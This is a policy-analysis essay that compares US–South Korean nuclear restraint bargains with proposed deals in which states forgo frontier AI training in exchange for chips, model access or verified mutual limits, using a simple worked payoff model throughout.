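South Korean officials refused twice that autumn. They said the plant was for research and asked why Washington accepted a much larger one in Japan. American officials replied that the South Korean plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. South Korea's ambassador in Washington admitted this point was "devastating". When another official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, a State Department official answered that the concern was the presence of a plutonium plant in South Korea, however good the inspections. In the worked model's terms, the United States wanted a longer rebuild time as well as warning of a violation.

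By December the two governments were arguing about who should move first. A South Korean vice minister asked for details of the civilian nuclear help South Korea would get for cancelling the reprocessing plant. In the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram to the embassy, Kissinger worried that Seoul might extract more and more American commitments while the plant was only "deferred". He told the ambassador that Washington preferred to get an assurance of cancellation before giving details, but would then immediately discuss help with making reactor fuel.

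South Korea moved first, ending its negotiations with France in January 1976. Giving up the plant was fairly safe because South Korea kept its scientists, its power reactors and, until December, Project 890. The most valuable American concession, the troops, had also been in place for 25 years. France had said it would accept cancellation if its company was compensated, and Canada had suspended talks on the research reactor. Kissinger later agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

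Park may have wanted the programme mainly to trade it away. Choi (2013), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues that Park used it as a "trump card" to keep American troops in the country, and that he had little to lose because the programme had achieved so little. This fits the *Washington Post* interview, but it fits less well with Park hiding the effort from Washington until late 1974 and keeping Project 890 going for almost a year after giving up the French plant. Choi accepts that Park wanted a nuclear option in case the Americans left, and Park may well have wanted both that option and a bargaining chip. South Korean records that could settle the question may no longer exist.

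### What protection does for the bargain

Schlesinger visited Seoul in August 1975 with both a threat and an assurance. According to the Pentagon history, he told Park that a South Korean effort to acquire nuclear weapons could undermine the alliance. He also said he foresaw "no basic changes over the next five years" in the number of American troops, a position that, according to the same history, the administration had not explicitly adopted. In Choi's account, the assurance ran only until 1977, but Schlesinger added that the Democrats would continue to support South Korea if they won the next election. Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, won that election after campaigning on withdrawing the ground troops.

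A promise about troop numbers is as hard to enforce as the promises made to Ukraine or Iran, but protection has advantages as a concession. South Korea cannot save it up and then build a bomb, as it could with money or fuel, and the United States can withdraw it if South Korea starts to build. South Korea would also see the troops leaving, because removing a division, unlike restoring sanctions, takes months of preparation and shipping. The nuclear umbrella is harder to observe because only a war would show whether an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea. The troops make that promise more believable, since a North Korean invasion would probably kill Americans at the outset.

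The United States also had its own reasons to protect South Korea. It wanted to contain China and the Soviet Union and to reassure Japan, and would have wanted this even if South Korea had been unable to build a bomb. The worked model leaves such motives out. Suppose that protecting the weaker state is worth an extra b per period to the stronger one. The highest credible concession then becomes

x ≤ w0 + d^n(w1 − w0) + b

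If b is 0.1, a state ten periods from a weapon can count on 0.439 instead of 0.339. At fourteen periods, its threat to build is no longer credible, but it can still count on 0.3 instead of 0.2. This may explain why a country that American analysts thought was at least ten years from a bomb could rely on such a large concession. But each American president decides how much protecting South Korea is worth, and Carter valued keeping troops there less than Ford had.

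### The planned withdrawal as a test

If South Korea gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for protection, its interest in them should have revived when that protection looked doubtful. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw American ground troops.

South Korean officials and newspapers began to discuss a nuclear option openly that May. In September the government let its engineers resume work on a longer-range missile, which it had suspended along with Project 890. They began test flights in April 1978. Former warhead designers were working on conventional high explosives, experience that would be useful if the nuclear programme restarted. South Korea had also bought laser equipment that the CIA thought might be for a small uranium-enrichment effort.

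But in June 1978 the CIA reviewed the evidence and found no sign that South Korea was designing or making nuclear weapons, stockpiling fissile material or trying to acquire a reprocessing plant. The agency thought the public discussion was partly meant to make Washington reconsider the withdrawal. Some South Korean researchers believed they should keep the nuclear option open while complying with American wishes. Doubts about protection therefore revived South Korea's interest in keeping the option, but apparently not the weapons programme itself.

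Carter's plan to withdraw American troops was an incomplete test of South Korea's nuclear restraint, because only about 1,500 troops left before he abandoned it in 1979. South Korea might have gone further if the rest had left. The United States had also blocked South Korea's most practical routes to plutonium, so the country could have avoided warhead work as much because it lacked the means as because it lacked interest.

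| Period | American protection | South Korean nuclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | Withdraws 20,000 troops; compensating aid falls behind | Studies a nuclear option from 1972; authorises warhead design in 1974 |
| 1975–76 | Promises to keep its troops; shows force against North Korea | Cancels the French plant, then suspends Project 890 |
| 1977–79 | Plans to remove ground troops and nuclear weapons; removes about 1,500 troops | Discusses a bomb openly; resumes missile work |
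| 1980–82 | New president, Ronald Reagan, reaffirms the commitment | Closes its remaining weapons programmes |
| From 1991 | Removes its nuclear weapons but keeps troops | Starts no weapons programme |

The first four rows fit the idea that South Korea was trading restraint for protection. The last row suggests that the troops mattered more than American warheads on South Korean soil, although the Soviet Union was also collapsing. South Korea's restraint was imperfect, since it conducted small experiments from 1980 to 2000 that broke its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to APLN's *The Long Saga of Nuclear ‘Vortex Politics’ in Korea*.

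It is unclear whether Park's hints about nuclear weapons helped keep American troops in South Korea. According to the National Security Archive (2017), Carter's secretaries of state and defence and senior officers in Seoul opposed the withdrawal, and they argued against it using new intelligence that North Korea's army was stronger than they had thought. Hayes and Moon argue that American officials opposed the plan for broader strategic reasons, and that Park's nuclear ambitions mainly damaged their trust in him.

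### Why the bargain has lasted

The United States and South Korea can each respond if the other breaks the bargain. The United States can withdraw its protection if South Korea starts a weapons programme, and South Korea can start one if that protection ends, because it has more than two dozen power reactors and a large nuclear industry. A South Korean newspaper estimated in 2016 that the country would need six months to produce fissile material, six to nine months to develop a detonation device, and a year and a half in total to arm itself. This puts South Korea in a much stronger position than Libya, or than Ukraine after its last warheads left.

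Coercion is an alternative explanation for much of what happened in 1976. Washington threatened the Kori II loan and, early that year, support for South Korea's whole nuclear power programme. Hayes and Moon still think Park gave way mainly because of demonstrations of American commitment. For example, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the Demilitarized Zone in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs, a bigger response than Park had expected. The CIA also cited Project 890's poor performance, which would have made it easier to give up.

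The threats and reassurances came so close together that no one can measure their separate effects. Threats alone are a weaker explanation for South Korea's restraint in the following decades, because the country became rich enough to build reactors without American loans. Chun Doo-hwan, the military ruler who took power after Park's assassination, also wanted Reagan to recognise his government, a motive that had little to do with troops. He closed the remaining nuclear weapons and missile programmes in 1981 or 1982, depending on the account.

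Trade dependence probably matters more now than it did under Park. South Korea relies on exports and imported uranium, and it could lose foreign markets and reactor fuel if it pursued a weapons programme. In the worked model, this would be a higher cost of building (k), which makes a deal easier to reach. But dependence did not stop Park from starting his programme, even though South Korea already relied heavily on American finance and foreign reactor technology.

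Democratisation cannot explain why the programme ended, because South Korea held its first free presidential election in decades in 1987, after the programme had ended. Most South Koreans also say they favour a bomb. In a 2021 poll by the Genron NPO, a Japanese think tank, 60.1% supported their country developing nuclear weapons, and later polls by South Korean institutes have generally found more than 70%. These results do not show what people would give up for a bomb, so they may overstate support for a programme that lost the country American protection. Democracy may still restrain the government because a secret programme is harder to hide in an open society, though Hayes and Moon point out that Park could not hide his even under a dictatorship.

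America's own interest in the alliance best explains why the United States has continued to protect South Korea, and the risk of losing that protection helps explain South Korea's restraint. Neither removes the uncertainty about what future American presidents will do. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump seemed relaxed about South Korea acquiring nuclear weapons. A president who does not mind that has less reason to offer protection in exchange for restraint, and South Korea would gain little influence over him by threatening to build a bomb.

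### Renegotiating the price

As North Korea's arsenal grew, South Korea sought firmer evidence that the United States would protect it. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in January 2023 that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat worsened. That April, he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning through a new Nuclear Consultative Group, and to make its forces more visible, including through a visit by a nuclear-armed submarine. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The declaration paired protection with restraint, but it was a political statement that a later president could disregard, and the United States alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

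The next round of concessions involved technology. After a summit in October 2025, Trump approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay underwater much longer than conventional ones (Space War, *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans*, 2025). In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States also promised to support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. As part of the wider deal, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

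Fifty years after blocking the French plant, the United States was offering to help South Korea towards the same capability. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would shorten South Korea's rebuild time, and so raise the concession needed to keep the country from building a weapon. They would also give South Korea better insurance against an American withdrawal. Submarine fuel would be harder to monitor, because safeguards agreements allow a state to remove nuclear material from normal inspection while it powers a naval reactor. Inspectors would need special arrangements to make sure none of it went into weapons.

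South Korea has received little of this so far. Formal talks on carrying out the summit deal began only in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula*). Later that month, the former American official Eliot Kang warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Yoon's remarks had preceded a stronger American assurance, but such talk is riskier when Seoul is asking for technology that could help it build a bomb. Trump and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, discussed submarines, enrichment and reprocessing for about half an hour in September, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026, *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme*). They also discussed transferring wartime command of South Korean forces from an American general to Seoul.

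On 6 November South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first vessel in the late 2030s. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the country still had no agreement on American fuel. Seoul wants a separate military agreement, citing American help for Australia's nuclear submarines as a precedent. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expected the party's nonproliferation advocates to seek further restrictions. A South Korean defence official pointed instead to longstanding bipartisan support for the alliance.

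The United States also wants South Korean companies to help expand nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere. In October an American official in Seoul called their participation "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korea could slow that cooperation if the fuel never came, a far less dangerous response than starting a weapons programme. But slowing it would also hurt South Korean companies, and would be a weak response to the withdrawal of American troops.

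## Offering access to AI in exchange for not building it

South Korea was not close to having a nuclear weapon when it agreed not to build one in return for protection that the United States also had its own reasons to provide. Most governments that might be asked to forgo frontier AI would be in a similar position, because few outside the United States and China could build it soon. In such a bargain, the stronger state (the leader) would provide advanced chips, use of its AI models or a share of the profits, and the weaker state (the follower) would agree not to build frontier AI.

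Researchers call such concessions benefit sharing. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* sorts them into development resources, access to advanced AI, and money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to join. Dennis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that some forms of sharing may also create security risks. However, most offers of AI access do not require the recipient to stop building anything.

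### Two proposals and a sale

The clearest offer of access for restraint is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress. It proposes that nine countries led by the United States develop advanced AI together, and that everyone else stop training frontier models. The limit would be 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model. Countries that stayed below it would be "in good standing" and would get cheap, restricted use of the project's models over the internet, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

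*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. Members could still train frontier models, but only under supervision and not in ways the agency considered too risky.

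The largest actual agreement is between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Under a May 2025 framework, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own and to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. In return, it could expect up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that a fifth of the chips would eventually go to G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company.

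| | Restraint required | Main concession | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | No training above 10^27 FLOP without permission | Restricted use of models, trade and a share of profits | Proposal |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No unsupervised or excessively risky training | The right to import advanced chips | Proposal |
| US–UAE partnership | No published limit on building frontier AI | Advanced chips, without licences since July 2026 | In force |

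The UAE partnership therefore sells access to AI. In its 2009 civil nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE agreed not to carry out enrichment or reprocessing on its soil. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* cites that agreement as evidence that the country can be trusted with sensitive technology, but mentions no similar promise about AI.

An offer can also discourage frontier development without asking for a promise. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This could work if most of the gain from AI comes from using it well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) suggests that it does, advising middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies. If so, a follower would lose little by not building frontier AI itself. But a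 government that has no wish to build it cannot keep its access by threatening to build.

The equity in Forethought's plan would probably not be worth much to any one follower. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. Even if annual profits reached $1 trillion, its share would be around $830 million. Access to the models would matter much more, but it is easier to withdraw than a shareholding.

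The follower would also have little say over whether it remained in good standing. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would together hold 15%, for a total of 67%. Removing a country's good standing would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the founders could do it without any votes from the countries that had agreed to stop building.

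### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June 2026, the AI company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered both Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5. It applied to every foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day because it saw no other way to comply.

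No foreign government had broken an agreement. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the US government strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that the flaw it had been shown was minor and that other public models could do the same things. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable was available worldwide again.

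The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence that the United States would cut off its partners permanently, but better evidence of how quickly it could do so. A letter ended access within hours, whereas in 2002 the United States and its partners needed about a month to stop oil shipments to North Korea, and the last delivery still arrived. The company also lost its American customers, but this did not prevent the order because the officials who issued it were not the ones losing the revenue.

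Some followers will look for suppliers that cannot do this. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to shift somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). How well such models protect a follower depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. The larger this gap, the more access is worth as a concession, but the more a follower loses by leaving a bad deal.

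### A target that moves

A nuclear weapon needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1994, but the AI frontier keeps advancing, so a follower that pauses development for a year may end up further behind than when it signed the agreement. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Belfield expected that training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is two hundred times the limit in Forethought's plan, although the project could raise the limit over time.

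To include this in the worked model, suppose a follower needs one period to build frontier AI when it signs, and each period of restraint adds one period to that time, up to five. The other numbers stay the same, so building at the outset is worth 4.6 to the follower.

With a fixed rebuild time of one period, 0.46 per period was enough. It no longer is, because once the rebuild time reaches five periods, the leader will pay at most 0.436. Four payments of 0.46 followed by 0.436 for ever are worth only 4.44 today, and a follower that foresees this will build instead. The first four payments therefore have to be larger. If each is y, the follower accepts when

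y(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561 × 4.362 ≥ 4.6

The last term on the left is the value today of receiving 0.436 from the fifth period on. The condition gives y ≥ 0.505. The leader would give that much because in those early periods the follower is still close enough to build if the leader stops giving.

| Follower's rebuild time | Lowest workable payment at first | Later payment |
|---|---|---|
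| Stays at 1 period | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grows from 1 to 5 over four periods | 0.505 for four periods | 0.436 |
| Grows from 1 to 5, with a 10% risk each later period that the leader stops paying | 0.629 for four periods | 0.436 |
| Grows by 1 each period without limit | 0.549 for thirteen periods | 0.2, which is no payment |

A slowly moving frontier is easier to handle than the dismantling of a nuclear plant because the follower loses only a little of its option to build in each period of restraint, and it can collect the payment for that period before losing any more. This divides the bargain into steps that no one has to negotiate. But if the rebuild time keeps growing, the leader cannot credibly promise permanent access. It can offer generous terms for thirteen periods, after which the follower should expect nothing. A follower that accepts a modest permanent payment instead has probably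 misjudged its future position.

The payments work only if the follower knows how fast it is falling behind, which is hard to judge when leading companies hold back their strongest models. A follower that thinks it is three periods behind the frontier may be ten behind. It then has less leverage than it thinks and may accept too little while it could still ask for more.

The model also assumes that the follower can start building when it chooses. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre to power, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, fifty times as much. The follower would also have to get its chips from the leader or the leader's allies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies,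 whereas the nuclear goods covered by export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A leader that cut off a follower's access to models would presumably also stop selling it chips, just when the follower wanted to build. By this measure, many countries are already in the last row of the original table, where a threat to build has no effect.

Rebuild time can also fall, depending on what the follower is trying to build. Matching the latest model may become harder while reaching a fixed level of capability becomes easier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that, as algorithms improve, a growing amount of existing hardware will be able to support dangerous AI work. If the leader mainly fears losing its lead, a follower that falls behind loses its influence. If the leader fears that another country will build a system capable of designing a bioweapon, the follower may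 keep or even gain influence, because it only needs to reach that capability.

If the leader also stopped advancing its AI, a follower that held back would not fall further behind each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances everywhere while preserving access to current AI. China itself is unlikely to accept a one-sided offer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that it will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

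### What the leader gives away

The leader worries that its concessions will help the follower build later. Nuclear bargains faced this problem too, but the United States could at least compensate North Korea with fuel oil, which is useless for making a bomb. Advanced chips, however, are the main input for frontier AI. A data centre that serves models to hospitals and banks can also train a new model if its chips are fast enough and well enough connected.

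Belfield thinks chips are safer to supply than this suggests because they are hard to stockpile. New generations come out so quickly that a buyer has to keep buying them to compete at the frontier, so the supplier can still punish a violation by stopping sales. In this respect, supplying chips is more like delivering oil than handing over a completed reactor.

However, older chips remain useful. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that many of the largest AI supercomputers still use Nvidia's H200, although the company has since released more powerful chips. With enough H200s, Chinese developers might train models that compete with American ones, and they had reportedly ordered more than two million. The article proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of the chips China can make itself, so that the American advantage stays roughly constant. Relying on exported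 chips to become outdated works better against a country that wants to lead in AI than against one that would settle for a dangerous system a few years behind the best.

Some American officials had similar concerns about the UAE. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that an early plan to approve about 100,000 chips a year grew to 500,000, and that some officials felt the United States had received too little in return and the May 2025 accord lacked detailed security conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company (Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). It attached security and reporting requirements.

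The rule of July 2026 removed most of this control. The UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences to buy advanced chips. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other country in the Middle East has this status. Just Security adds that G42 can now buy millions of chips, and that the limits on China's remote use of Emirati data centres disappeared because they had been conditions of the licences. It found no new Emirati security commitments in return. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter et al., 2026) explains that some restrictions on users and purposes still apply. If Washington later asked the UAE not to build frontier AI, it would have to offer something other than access to chips, which the UAE already has.

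People carry know-how from one project to the next, but they can also leave. One report estimated that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated there, compared with more than half in Singapore and over 90% in Israel. The UAE would have trouble sustaining a breakout if the war or American pressure drove foreign specialists away.

A follower could also use its restricted access to a model to improve its own systems through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Stealing the model would save it more time, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the file of numbers it consists of, can run the model without repeating the training. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could be expected to stop organised criminals or insiders.

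A stolen model can therefore suddenly cut the rebuild time, and the agreed concessions may then be too small. If a model's weights are instead released to everyone, the follower no longer needs the leader's permission to use a strong model. But it also gains less by building one, so the leader has less reason to offer concessions to prevent that.

The concession largely determines which government takes the greater risk. Forethought's plan lets countries in good standing use models but allows only members to buy frontier chips, so a follower would be left with nothing if the leader withdrew access. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the follower would still have working hardware, so the leader would have to worry about what the follower might train on it.

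### Remedies for a dependent state

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question what recourse other countries would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements. Several remedies would give those countries leverage, though most would worry the party in control.

A Forethought newsletter suggests that middle powers invite American AI companies to build data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access. This would reassure the follower, because the leader cannot easily take the data centres back. But the June order applied everywhere outside the United States, so a company running Mythos in Abu Dhabi would have had to switch it off there too. The follower would still have the chips, but could use them only for whatever other models it had.

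Belfield describes chips that need a regular signed certificate from another party and slow down or stop without it. These would reassure a leader worried about diversion, but would also let the leader disable a follower's data centres as easily as it can now cut off a model. A less drastic design limits the speed of connections between chips, which makes it hard to combine them for frontier training but leaves them useful for running models. This is the better compromise because it restricts the training the follower agreed to forgo without taking away the use of AI it was promised in return.

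Chips on a state's own territory are also poor insurance if a neighbour can destroy them. Iranian missiles and drones struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, according to Just Security.

**Stored model weights.** The leader could place a sealed or encrypted copy of a current model in the follower's country, for use if access stops. American and Iranian negotiators considered a similar arrangement for centrifuges. The stored copy would reassure the follower at first, but it would become outdated, so the leader would have to keep replacing it. The weights could also be stolen and, unlike a stolen centrifuge, copied for any number of other users.

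In the worked model, such a copy would raise what the follower receives without a deal, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.3 per period. The follower would keep that income even after its threat to build no longer worked. But the leader could not withdraw the copy as a punishment, and the follower would have less to gain from building, so its threat would stop working after eleven periods instead of fourteen. A stored copy therefore mainly limits the follower's losses and does little to make the leader keep providing more.

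Forethought's plan splits the encrypted weights among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The United States could not unlock them alone, and six of its partners could do so without American consent. This protects the founders from one another, but countries that had only stopped building AI would hold no part of the key.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* takes the idea of joint ownership from Intelsat, which ran the global satellite network before its privatisation in 2001. Intelsat's members invested capital and received returns, satellite service and access to technical information. An owner that can inspect the technology and place its own engineers in the project falls less far behind than a customer does. This reassures the follower but gives the leader another possible source of leaks. Shares alone would reassure the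 follower less, because a leader with 52% of the votes could still make most decisions without its partners.

The plan therefore gives every founder access to kill switches in the project's data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a related idea in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A kill switch could replace a follower's threat to build its own AI, because the switch would not weaken as the frontier moved further away. But it would have to work before the leader could copy the weights elsewhere or disable it, and any partner could use it to blackmail the leader. The Forethought newsletter suggests that allies might destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Few leaders would sign an agreement that invited such an attack, and a follower might hesitate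 to attack the country that defended it.

The UAE's version of joint ownership protects the leader. G42 will lose its licence-free access to chips if it does not become an American company by 10 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of it. Washington would gain more oversight of the chips, and the company most likely to build frontier AI for the UAE would be subject to American law.

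**Payments in advance.** The leader could make early payments to the follower, as in the model. Money is safer for the leader to give than chips because it does not directly shorten the rebuild time, but the leader still has to trust the follower not to spend it on a new AI programme. Long contracts for computing capacity would be harder to misuse, but a government could suspend them by order, as happened with access to Mythos.

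In the US–UAE partnership, the follower pays. The UAE has committed $1.4 trillion to investment in the United States, and American officials reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing it to fulfil its pledges. These investments may give American companies and politicians a reason to defend the relationship, but American courts and sanctions can also reach them, so they reassure Washington more than Abu Dhabi. The UAE's ambassador says his country is "not hedging", but MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, has put more money into a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, which looks like a modest hedge.

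**A domestic research base.** A follower that kept its researchers and trained smaller models could stop its rebuild time from growing. In the worked model, it could then stay one period from the frontier and accept 0.46 indefinitely, as in the table's first row. Keeping a research base reassures the follower more than any promise of access, but it exposes the leader to a quick breakout. The two governments could agree on a limit for training runs and monitor it, but the researchers would still know how to exceed it.

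Few countries could afford a base that close to the frontier. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million in 2024 and projected $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The Forethought newsletter advises middle powers against trying to develop frontier AI themselves. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but argues that together they can preserve some independence. A shared laboratory would spread the cost, though its members would have to agree on when to use it.

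Specialising in part of the supply chain is cheaper, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes it among four strategies for gaining more control over AI. Winter-Levy thinks such chokepoints are useful in almost every future, and most useful when the frontier moves fast and the best models are far ahead of the rest. A country that makes essential equipment can respond to a broken promise by cutting off supply, without having to build frontier AI, and its leverage can last as long as the leader needs the equipment. The leader risks an interruption in supply, but not a secret breakout.

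The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have this kind of leverage, while the UAE has mainly money and energy. Belfield suggests that allies excluded from an American project could combine their chip industries, researchers and cheap electricity in a rival one, or at least slow the American project by withholding supplies. But he doubts that the East Asian allies would go through with it, because they rely on the United States for their defence against China. South Korea could hold back chips if it lost access to American models, but it would have to consider what Washington might then do about the American troops stationed there.

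## A mutual limit on AI training between the United States and China

The United States and China can both build frontier AI, so neither is likely to stop in return for access to the other's models. Each would have to offer its own restraint. Each would then fear both that the other was training in secret and that the other would openly abandon the deal once a response no longer hurt it much. In the nuclear bargains, the stronger state mostly had one of these fears and the weaker state the other.

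Both countries would be better protected than Libya or Ukraine were. A government that only limits training keeps its chips, data centres and researchers, so it can respond to a broken promise by training again. But the same assets make its own promise easy to break. In the worked model's terms, both rebuild times stay short, and the deal depends on each side detecting a violation early enough to respond.

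### Who would report what to whom

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a hypothetical agreement of this kind. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation on certain chips, and let monitors follow it.

The two governments would pass laws requiring AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If something did not match, the secretariat would ask for access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate, or either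 side could evade the limit by training there.

The agreement would allow training runs of any size if they were declared, so it would give each country warning without capping what either builds. A country that declared a run would lose the advantage of surprise but keep the model, and its rival would gain time to respond. Daley thinks both might accept this if they expected development to continue and neither thought a short lead would last. If a lead could become permanent, the leading country would have no reason to join, because warning would mainly help its rival catch up.

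### Showing enough without showing too much

Governments often refuse arms control because they expect the other side to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but that the main obstacle to arms control is what else the inspectors would learn. Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

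In the model, one state can arm while another monitors it and can respond with war or its own arms build-up. For a deal to hold, monitoring must make cheating so likely to fail that the first state would rather comply. It must also reveal so little of military value that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. An appendix extends these results to two states that can both arm.

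Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn at once if its rival cheated and would be no worse off than without a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of the weapons. Deals fail because inspections also reveal other things. This creates a second commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot promise to ignore what it has seen.

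A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose that keeping a limit on AI training is worth 5 to each country, and that an open race is worth 4 to each because both spend more and take greater risks. A country that completes a prohibited run in secret gains a lead worth L. If p is the chance that its rival detects the run in time and starts racing too, cheating is worth (1 − p)L + 4p. Each country complies when this is no more than 5, which means

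p ≥ (L − 5)/(L − 4)

If a secret lead is worth 7, the chance of detection must be at least two-thirds.

Suppose next that satellites and spies would detect a secret training run 20% of the time without the inspected country's help. Raising that rate requires inspections, which also reveal the inspected country's weaknesses. Each additional 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.2 to what the inspecting country would get by breaking the deal first and racing. At a detection rate of 70%, breaking the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting country, as much as keeping it, so the inspected country cannot safely allow more inspections.

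| Value of a secret lead | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest rate the inspected country can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 33% | 70% | Yes |
| 6 | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 7 | 67% | 70% | Barely |
| 9 | 80% | 70% | No |

Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements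 covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the rivalries were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Iraq had another reason to resist, because it believed the sanctions would never end. The warships are the most persuasive evidence, because the same governments agreed to limit the weapons they could count from outside but failed to limit armies and air forces.

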